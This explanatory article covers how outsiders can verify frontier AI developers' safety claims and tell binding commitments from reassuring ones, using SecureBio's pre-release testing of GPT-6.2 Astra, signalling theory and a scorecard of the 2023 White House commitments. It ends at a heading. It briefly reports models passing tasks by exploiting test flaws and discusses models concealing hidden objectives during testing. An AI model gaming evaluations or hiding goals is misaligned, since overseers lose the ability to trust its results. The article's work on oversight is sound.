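# How AI developers' safety claims can be verified, and which safety measures bind them

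## What does it mean to verify an AI developer's safety claim?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are used in chatbots, coding tools and software agents that work for hours on their own. These frontier developers also tell the public how dangerous their models are. A safety claim is a statement by a developer that bears on the risk of harm. It can be about a model, a safeguard, a company practice or the developer's future conduct. Verifying a claim means that an outsider checks whether it is true, using evidence that the developer cannot easily fake or select.

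Most safety claims appear in a few types of company document. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it will apply. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. A company usually publishes a system card with each major model, which describes the tests it ran and their results. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the dangers of the company's models and the state of its safeguards.

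Verifying a claim is narrower than evaluating a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for anything that measures the properties of a system or a company, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true. A tester who finds that a model scores 61% on a virology exam has evaluated it, but whether the score also verifies a claim depends on what the developer had said about the model.

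### Four kinds of claim

Some claims concern what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) states that the model Astra meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of the company's framework. OpenAI means that Astra, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it along the way. An outsider can confirm such a claim with a demonstration. It is harder to confirm that a model lacks an ability. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol, a model it launched that November, below "High" for AI self-improvement (roughly, the ability to do AI research). No single failed test can confirm that rating, because the tester may not have drawn out an ability the model has.

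Other claims concern how well a safeguard works. Companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and OpenAI's safeguards should stop its models from helping anyone evade that screening. Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, the biosecurity group SecureBio asked it for this kind of help. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the versions with full production safeguards refused every request.

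Other safety claims are about what the company did. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that they had slowed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, to improve safety. Cotra (2026) relays both statements in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The evidence for them is in training logs, schedules and records of computer use, so nobody can check them by talking to the finished model. Talking to the model also can't confirm a company's claim to have secured its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy.

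A promise is different again, because there is no fact to check when a company makes it. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access for outside evaluators, after a similar pledge from Anthropic. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that this pilot appeared much more restrictive than the pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of partners. He thought it plausible that the agreements satisfied a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord, but concluded that they fell short of Altman's pledge. Until a promise is due, outsiders can only ask what consequences the company would face for breaking it. Those consequences distinguish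 binding measures from merely reassuring ones.

### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Much of the evidence is secret because developers disclose only part of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the model's results on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the main difficulties for policymakers, but it also describes legitimate reasons for companies to withhold information about training data, such as protecting intellectual property and security. Publishing everything would not be a solution, because some details could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

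Companies never release some models to the public, and release others months after staff have begun using them. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on the models companies use internally. Testing a company's public product would not reveal whether its internal models lack safeguards.

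Interpreting the evidence also takes expertise, and most of that expertise is inside the companies, according to a Fortune piece (2026) on the FRONTIER Act, a proposal for independent verification. Skilled outsiders also face costs. One tester quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) wanted to work with serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the tester would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

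The hardest problem is that the developer being judged chooses the evidence. It decides whether its own model is too risky to release, but it also wants to release quickly and hold its place in the market. Brundage and colleagues say that when developers do give outsiders access, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, says at the top of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI changed anything.

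Suppose two companies each announce that their new model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon. One hired virologists and spent months testing the model, while the other ran a public benchmark over a weekend. Customers and officials can't tell the two claims apart from the announcements alone, and the careless company has paid far less to make its claim. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it wherever buyers cannot see the quality of safety work. Audits would reveal the difference, but they also cost money. If only the careful companies submit to audits, they take on another expense that their rivals avoid, so Brundage and colleagues want participation to be wide.

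How much an outsider can verify depends partly on their access to the model. With black-box access, testers send the model queries and read its outputs, sometimes along with the reasoning it writes before an answer. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets testers inspect the weights and all the internal activity, and train the model further to see how it then behaves. These definitions follow *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which treats information about the model and time to test it as separate questions. Testing time is often short. For example, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

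The terms for levels of access are not yet settled. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating accidents, uses "grey-box" for someone, typically a business running another company's system, who has logs and deployment records but cannot see inside the model. In that paper, the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after the accident.

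### The steps of a verification

To verify a claim, someone has to state it precisely, say what evidence would refute it, gather the evidence needed to check it, show that this evidence applies to the system in use, and report the result. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

A safety claim has to be precise before anyone can verify it, and many are worded so that nothing could prove them false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. "This model, with these safeguards, refuses requests of this type" meets that definition, but "Our model is safe" is too vague to. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to state the model, its settings, its tools, its safeguards and the budget they allowed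 it. The budget can change the result. When UK AISI raised the limit in one set of hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing. A claim that a model cannot do something is therefore incomplete unless it includes how much effort went into getting the model to do it.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying companies' claims about the risk that humans lose control of AI, because those claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or disprove. In her view, outsiders should first produce and publish their own evidence. This objection is reasonable for loss of control, which has no settled method of measurement, but it is much weaker for claims about refusals, which a tester can count.

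A safety claim also needs a definition of what evidence would refute it, preferably set before the test. A single real success disproves a claim that a model cannot do a task, but models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Its initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers threw out successes that exploited such flaws.

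The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two ways an outsider can obtain evidence. In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider reviews how the developer ran its own tests and whether they support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the outsider applies different methods. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra was closer to a robustness assessment, because OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability but SecureBio kept control of the methodology. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI also supplied a version without biological safeguards, since refusals can mask a model's knowledge. That version scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

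Verifying a safety claim also requires knowing which system the evidence describes. Astra has two layers of protection. The model itself can decline a request, and separate programs called classifiers can block it. SecureBio switched the classifiers off in an early version and found that the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading DNA screening, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then sent an updated version, which refused 100%. The claim that the model refuses these requests by itself was therefore true only of the updated version, which had almost the same name as the early one. The early version's weakness mattered because attackers can sometimes get past classifiers, and a developer may turn them off for trusted customers.

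SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. Readers still need a reason to believe that OpenAI released what SecureBio tested and that later updates did not invalidate the results. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Reporting determines what everyone else learns from an evaluation. SecureBio published its report on December 2, two weeks after the release, and covered both the weak early version and the repaired one. It also explained that its knowledge scores exclude refused questions, so they measure the model's knowledge and provide little information about how much help an ordinary user would get.

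### The 2020 report and what came after

This way of treating safety statements took shape at a workshop in April 2019, which led to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al.) a year later. AI companies were then publishing many ethics principles, but the principles weren't binding, and people outside a company could seldom tell whether it followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* compared the situation with flying, where passengers rely on the technology, norms, laws and institutions around air travel rather than on the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

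"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed ten mechanisms. Four are institutional and work on people's incentives: third-party audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), bounties for people who find bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents. Three concern software. Audit trails record how a company built and deployed a system, interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside it, and privacy-preserving machine learning backs up promises about personal data. The last three concern hardware: secure hardware for AI, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for academics' computing so that they can test industry's results. With such measurements, an auditor who finds more computing power in a company than its declared projects account for would have reason to ask about undeclared ones.

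They used "verification" to mean showing that a claim is likely or unlikely to be true, which falls well short of mathematical proof. They accepted that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

Red teaming and outside testing have since become ordinary parts of a major release, but auditing has moved more slowly. In January 2026, Brundage and a different group of co-authors wrote that audits with deep access to non-public information were not yet a regular practice. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much an audit can establish, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach the lowest level. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access that any customer has.

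Trusted execution environments are sealed parts of a processor that even the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. The 2020 paper criticised their availability only on ordinary chips and not on the specialised ones that AI increasingly uses. Researchers have since designed ways to use them for checking AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, cites a 2025 design for running safety benchmarks inside such an environment and a 2026 scheme for auditing how a company adapts and runs a secret model. Charnock and colleagues caution that privacy-preserving tools of this general type probably have to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale.

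### Who does the checking

Developers hold the evidence and mostly decide who sees it. They have their own reasons to give outsiders access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions catching blind spots and building trust in the company's own evaluations. A developer that passes a hard audit may also win customers who would otherwise hesitate.

Private evaluators do much of the outside testing. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks and reviews companies' risk assessments, Apollo Research looks for deception and deliberate underperformance, and SecureBio covers biology. Their access depends largely on the companies' goodwill. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, thinks testing usually happens at the wrong time, just before a public launch. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he told Axios.

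Governments have set up testing institutes, mainly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. UK AISI describes its work as an independent check on companies' claims about capabilities and safety. It does not certify any system as safe, because it considers the science not yet developed enough.

Regulators can compel developers to provide what other checkers have to request, but people disagree about how much of the checking regulators should do themselves. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, as with company accounts. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that no single institution should control oversight of AI. They also cite the failure of Enron's auditors as a warning about audit firms that depend on a few large clients.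 In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls on signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It does not specify what that means in practice, and developers and evaluators still settle the terms in private contracts.

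## How can a measure that constrains a developer be told from one that only reassures?

When outside evaluators with full access to a company find that it has broken a safety promise, the company has reason to care only if the finding has consequences. People often treat whether outsiders can check a safety claim and whether anything happens if the claim is false as one question. The two answers are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

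California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Anyone can check whether a company has put one online, and the state can seek a fine if it hasn't. It is much harder to check whether the company does what the framework says.

Altman's pledge of "employee level" access for evaluators was also easy to check, and reporters and commentators soon pointed out that OpenAI's pilot looked narrower. The visible consequence for OpenAI was some critical coverage.

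Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows the reverse: the penalties were heavy, but the violation was hard to detect. The company's diesel cars carried software that recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions during them. Volkswagen eventually paid tens of billions of dollars, but it had sold the cars for years before anyone caught it. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* cites the scandal as a sign of how hard it is to verify claims even about cars, a much narrower technology than AI. A developer that misdescribed a model used only by its own staff might also face large fines and be just as hard to catch.

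OpenAI and Anthropic say they slowed reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't check this, and it is unclear what either company would lose if it had exaggerated.

No penalty is needed if the developer cannot break its commitment. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this a foreclosure guarantee. They write about governments, and ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One such guarantee would be to build AI systems that reliably refuse to help with such a threat. Outsiders would still have to verify even a perfect guarantee. In this case, the rivals would need to believe that the systems they know of do refuse, that nobody has since retrained them, and that there are no secret ones.

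### When a promise binds

Most measures leave a breach possible and try to make it unprofitable. Let G be what a company gains by breaking its promise, p the probability that outsiders detect the breach, and L the penalty that follows. Breaking the promise is worth G − pL to the company on average, compared with keeping it. The promise therefore binds when

p × L > G

In a hypothetical example, a company has promised three months of outside testing before each release. Skipping the tests would earn it an extra $200 million, and the penalty for skipping them is $1 billion. If the company has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is $100 million, so it gains by breaking the promise. The promise binds only if the chance of being caught is above 20%, the point at which the expected penalty equals the $200 million gain. If the penalty were only $50 million, the promise wouldn't bind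 even if the company were certain to be caught.

The penalty can be a fine, but customers may also leave, staff may resign, and investors may sue. These losses are harder to estimate than a fine. A company and its critics can honestly disagree about their size, but only the company's own estimate affects its behaviour.

Detection also has to lead to a penalty. An auditor who doubles the rate of detection achieves little if nobody acts on the reports. Suppose the company has a 30% chance of being caught, but a regulator imposes the $1 billion penalty in only half of the cases it learns about. The effective probability of a penalty is then 15%, and the expected loss is $150 million, less than the $200 million gain.

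Brundage proposes raising p by paying people who report false claims about AI, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. One example is a lab that deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors. Ideally, the programme would pay few bounties, because companies would expect to be caught before long and so would rarely cheat. A badly designed programme could leak trade secrets or tempt people to create the misconduct they then report.

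G can also change after the promise is made. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift" problem, in which a cost that deters a country today may look trivial once AI has made that country far richer or stronger. The same can happen with companies. If skipping the tests on the next model is worth $2 billion instead of $200 million, the $1 billion penalty no longer deters the company, even if detection is certain, and the promise stops binding although its wording hasn't changed. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which the people in charge are replaced or change their minds. For example, a chief executive who cares about the company's reputation may be succeeded by one who doesn't.

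### When a signal separates careful firms from careless ones

The inequality above assumes that a company will break a promise whenever doing so is profitable. Some companies would keep their promises anyway, but outsiders can't learn much about which ones by asking. Economists call messages that cost nothing and bind nobody "cheap talk". Such messages can be informative when the two sides want similar things, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, adds that a good record or repeated dealings can also make a speaker credible. But careful and careless developers both want customers and officials to trust them. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves, for a model of conflict and cooperation, that costless messages carry no information when every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate. In the same model, even a very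 small difference in what the message costs each type restores some of the information.

That is the argument for costly signals, acts that a developer with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. The best-known work applying this idea to AI is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It takes four kinds of cost from the study of international relations. These costs differ in when the sender incurs them and whether its later conduct changes their size.

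| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, or accounting for chips in data centres |
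| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands but not sunk costs, because the sender can't recover a sunk cost whether or not it keeps its word. Observers can learn what the sender cares about from sunk and instalment costs, but these costs don't by themselves give the sender a reason to behave well afterwards.

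The report's own company example has this weakness. According to Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that followed ChatGPT by delaying the release of its chatbot Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. They class the delay as an instalment cost. The delay was some evidence of Anthropic's priorities at the time, but an outsider couldn't rule out more ordinary reasons for it, and it didn't limit the company's next release. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out, and Fortune (2024) relays her account that the board's conflict with Altman came to a head after the report was published.

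A signal can distinguish a careful company from a careless one if it costs the careful company less than being believed is worth, and the careless company more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being believed is worth $40 million to each of the two companies that make the same claim about biological weapons. A deep audit would cost the careful company $10 million, because its test records are in order. It would cost the careless one $60 million, because that company would have to run the missing tests and postpone its launch. The careful company would gain $30 million by agreeing to the audit and the careless one would lose $20 million, so only the careful company agrees, and observers can tell the two apart.

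In general, a signal separates the two when

cost < benefit for the careful company, and cost > benefit for the careless one.

A week's review of documents might cost $2 million for a company that has already done the work and $5 million for one that hasn't. Both would agree to it, so their agreement wouldn't show which was which. If an audit cost them $50 million and $150 million, both would refuse. Part of designing an audit is therefore making it cheap for firms that have already done the work.

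A safety measure's expense alone does not distinguish a careful company from a careless one. A $30 million donation to safety research costs both the same. If that were enough to earn trust, both would give it. If earning trust took $50 million, neither would, because trust is worth less than that to them. When both companies benefit equally from being trusted, a measure can distinguish them only if it costs the careless one more.

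The benefit may not be equal, though. Suppose the careless company plans a product that officials would block if they knew the facts, and being believed is therefore worth $80 million to it. It would now pay the $60 million. Patell and Guest make this argument against sunk costs, reasoning that a state that intends to dominate its rivals gains more from lulling them than a restrained state does, so it will match any sunk cost the restrained state would bear. They reach the same conclusion about instalment costs. They see more promise in costs that depend on later conduct, but doubt that anyone could make those costs large enough.

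CSET is more optimistic and presents all four kinds as useful. Which view is right depends on whether a bad actor gains more from trust than a good one. Patell and Guest assume that the actor stands to gain something close to permanent world dominance, and few companies do. But their argument still partly applies when the stakes are smaller, because a firm with something to hide may value reassurance more than its rivals do.

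Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, instead asks how hard it is to send a signal when what it implies is untrue. Some gazelles leap high when they see a predator. A slow gazelle can't do this convincingly, so the leap is good evidence of agility. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have bright colours too. A published list of ethical principles is like the colouring, since any company can write one. A demonstration that a model finds unknown security flaws is more like the leap, because a weak model cannot do it. Claims that a model is weak are easier to fake, since the model or its developer may hold back.

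Rosenstock thinks that saying a signal requires a sacrifice and saying it is hard to fake are two ways to describe the same thing, and cites an earlier model, built with Cailin O'Connor, in which players who had cheated could apologize before the next round. Cooperation could evolve if apologizing required a sacrifice or was hard to fake, but only if the same players met often enough and some of them risked trusting first. A company that expects to deal with the same regulator and evaluators for years is in a better position to be believed than one making a single announcement.

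### Measures that only reassure

A signal becomes less reliable once people reward it, because companies then have a reason to produce it without what it used to indicate. Rosenstock tells the story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras to reduce the number of snakes, and found that people had started breeding the snakes.

AI has had a similar problem with benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined safety benchmarks whose scores tend to rise with a model's general capability. A company can then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. This happens partly for public relations and partly out of habit, because people tend to treat anything from a safety team as safety research. The paper recommended designing tests whose scores don't track general capability.

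*Beware safety-washing*, an essay modelled on criticism of "greenwashing", uses the word more broadly, for misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company prioritizes safety. Typical examples are publicizing a safety team that has little power and using "safety" to mean only that a model is polite and unbiased. The essay's most useful point is that a company has less reason to do safety work if it can get the credit from the label alone. In the inequality for signals, the label costs almost nothing and brings the full benefit, so every firm adopts it.

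Accusations of safety-washing often assume bad faith, which outsiders can seldom show. Rosenstock warns against treating every misleading signal as deliberate, and writes that intentions "are not the sorts of things that can be detected". Staff may sincerely believe the principles they draft, and the document may still be useless for predicting what the company will do. Kim (2026), in *AI Safety Rhetoric*, also leaves sincerity aside, and distinguishes public commitments that bind a company from those that serve as a "blame shield", which reassures critics and keeps the company's options open. Kim's test is whether anything in the company's operations becomes harder to reverse after it makes the commitment.

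An organisation can adopt measures that only reassure without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) argues that organisations adopt many rules, offices and programmes because society expects them to. These bring legitimacy and money whether or not they improve the work. But rules written for public approval often fit the daily work badly, so organisations "decouple" their formal structure from the work, keeping the structure in place while the work goes on separately. Goals become vague, so that a hospital aims to treat patients rather than cure them. Inspections become ceremonial, because a real inspection would expose the gap between the formal structure and the work.

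Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find the product difficult to judge, as with schools and research units. AI safety fits that description well. They also thought that outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often accept credentials at face value, which is easier and more predictable than inspecting the work. So a regulator that asks only whether a company has a safety framework may help keep the framework ceremonial.

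They took no position on whether this is harmful overall. Displays of confidence can commit people to making things work behind the scenes, and may even be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts. Someone could defend a young safety team the same way, since even a team set up for show hires people who care about the problem, and they may gain influence later.

*Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) measured decoupling among Chinese companies as the extent to which their disclosures about AI exceeded their actual AI activity. Companies that overstated more were more likely to receive government innovation subsidies but no more likely to face regulatory inquiries at the time, although investigations could come later as evidence accumulated. These findings are correlations, and they concern claims about using AI rather than making it safe. They are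 still consistent with the first inequality, since the gain came early and quick detection was unlikely.

Audits are the usual remedy for decoupling, but they can become ceremonial too. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in the 1990s that Britain was having an "audit explosion", in which auditing spread from company accounts to institutions such as hospitals and universities. Auditors couldn't judge all of this work directly, so they checked each organisation's own systems of control, and organisations reshaped themselves to be easy to audit. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they could reassure people without revealing much. An audit of an AI company would be such a ritual if the auditor confirmed that the company had a procedure for assessing biological risk and that the right people had signed the forms, but didn't check whether the assessment was correct.

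Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* disputes Power's account, while acknowledging its extraordinary success in both the social sciences and serious journalism. Auditing controls, such as checking that a company's alarms work, is still useful even if the auditor can't say whether there is a fire.

The evidence for a safety claim can also be too weak to support it, even when everyone involved is diligent. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A test of outputs can show that a model has an ability, or put bounds on its bias. They argue that it cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during the test produces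 the same results as a model without one. A fragile claim may still be true, but readers may give it more weight than the evidence supports.

### Six questions to put to any measure

There is no generally accepted test for telling binding measures from those that only reassure. The proposals come from different fields and had different purposes. CSET wanted to help governments judge each other's intentions, Seth and Sankarapu ask whether evidence supports a claim, and Meyer and Rowan were explaining why organisations look alike. Their ideas combine reasonably well into a list of questions.

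1. Is the measure specific enough that the developer could break it? A promise to take "appropriate precautions" is compatible with almost any conduct. A promise to give a named evaluator three months with the final model is not.

2. Who decides that the developer has triggered it? Many safety frameworks demand stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold of capability, and the company usually makes that judgement itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Sol. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which the verifier or another independent body sets minimum thresholds before the test. The developer could agree to stricter ones but not to looser ones.

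3. Who can see a breach? It may be a few executives, the whole staff, an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, or anyone with an internet connection. The answer largely determines p. In the same pilot, the verifier would publish a report whatever the outcome, so that a developer could not bury a failed test.

4. Who can revoke it, and how fast? A company can usually rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic has done. Changing a contract takes the other party's consent, and changing a statute takes a legislature. A notice period also helps, since it gives outsiders time to object before the old promise lapses.

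5. What does a breach cost, and who pays? The useful comparison is with the gain, so a fine that sounds large may be small next to the value of an early launch. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which a government would deposit assets, recover them if it kept its commitment and forfeit them if it did not. An AI company could do the same with money held by a trustee. They note that escrow for such a purpose has little precedent.

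6. Has it ever changed a decision? A delayed launch or a withdrawn model is good evidence that a measure has force, provided that the company would otherwise have gone ahead.

SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra verified a safety claim without binding the developer. The claim, which concerned refusals, was specific, and SecureBio published what it found. OpenAI repaired the early version's weakness, so the testing probably improved the model the company released. But nothing in the published account suggests that OpenAI had to wait for SecureBio's approval or would have faced a penalty for releasing the early version.

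A good deterrent may leave no record of having stopped anything, because companies never test it. Brundage hopes whistleblower bounties will work this way. But a measure that only reassures leaves no such record either. Records of close calls can help tell the two apart by showing whether staff dropped or altered a plan because they expected the measure to catch it.

### Where the criteria can mislead

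A measure that binds nobody can still be useful. SecureBio's report gave customers and officials facts they could not have obtained themselves. Critics can quote even a vague public promise. Kim points out that nobody can invoke a commitment a company never made, and treats public language as a possible first step towards accountability. A company that gets no credit for modest promises may stop making them, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

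Costly signals can be wasteful, because money that a company burns to prove its good faith can't be spent on safeguards. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) analyses this problem for states that want to show an adversary their resolve. Ordinarily, the signal has to be costly enough to discourage imitation. But if a state can commit to how it will signal before it learns how resolved it will be, it can't deviate later. The signal then no longer has to discourage imitators, so the state can use the least costly act available. In some cases, not taking a costly act can even indicate greater resolve. Laws could supply this kind of commitment. If the result carries over to AI, a rule that made every developer disclose the same test results on a fixed date might reveal as much as a voluntary sacrifice, and cost less.

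Audiences also misread signals. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A developer that delays a model because it lacks computing power may get credit for caution, while one that keeps test details secret for good security reasons may look evasive. When a company sends several signals at once, such as a strict safety policy and a lobbying campaign against regulation, observers have to decide which to believe, and the theory of costly signals doesn't settle that question.

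A rule can also bind developers firmly but restrict the wrong thing. Suppose a law forbade the public release of any model before an outside evaluator had tested it, and was enforced with inspectors in every company and ruinous fines. It would do well on all six questions, but it would do nothing about models that a company uses only internally, where Hobbhahn argues much of the danger now lies. It might even make things worse by giving companies a reason to keep their strongest models in-house. The inequalities show whether a developer will keep a promise, but someone still has to judge whether keeping it would make anyone safer.

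## How well have companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

Since 2023, governments have persuaded AI companies to sign four main sets of safety promises, none of which includes a penalty for breaking it. A company that breaks one mainly risks its reputation, and with it some customers and staff. The record therefore gives a fair idea of what companies do when little else pushes them to keep their promises.

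### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and can't do, research the harm AI might do to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

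The first version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance.

Early checks relied on asking the companies. MIT Technology Review questioned the seven original signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories such as Amazon for statements on their progress.

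Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed the companies more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and searched for documents in which each of the 16 companies showed that it met them. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, using material published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

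The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Scores for individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Companies, out of 16, with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report the model's capabilities | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
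| Report inappropriate uses of the model | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team all the risk areas listed | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven got credit for a forum that shares information about risks. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average of the eight commitments, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which is still better than the result for any other commitment.

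### Do companies keep the promises that suit their business?

Companies may keep a promise when doing so also helps them make money. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score for reporting capabilities to market forces, and it is hard to sell a model without telling customers what it can do. Content labelling also fits this explanation, because six of the eight companies that make audio or image models sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the industry's labelling standard. They had promised to support something they were already building.

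Two other results seem to contradict the idea that companies keep promises that serve their own interests. Companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent theft of their model weights, yet weight security had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Bounties for finding flaws also help a company, and they only work if outsiders know about them, but eight companies scored zero on outside reporting of flaws, and the average was 34%.

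The weight-security result is weak evidence of what companies do, because the researchers counted only published information, and publishing details of defences may help an attacker. A firm could guard its weights well and still score zero. Some signatories also mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The bounty result is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues connect it to earlier findings that company policies discourage outside researchers, who may fear legal action. Outside testers can embarrass a company as well as help it, which may be why the commercial incentive is weaker than it first appears.

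No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, although doing so would probably be cheap and good publicity. Business interest therefore explains the best-kept promises better than the neglected ones.

It is also unclear whether signing changed how companies behaved. Wang and colleagues didn't measure what companies were doing before they signed, so a company could score well without having changed. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

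Sharing information with government has become more common since the study. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic met this promise, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. By then, a specific agency was asking for a specific kind of access, and it is easier to tell whether a company has granted that than whether it has "shared information".

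### Seoul and the safety frameworks

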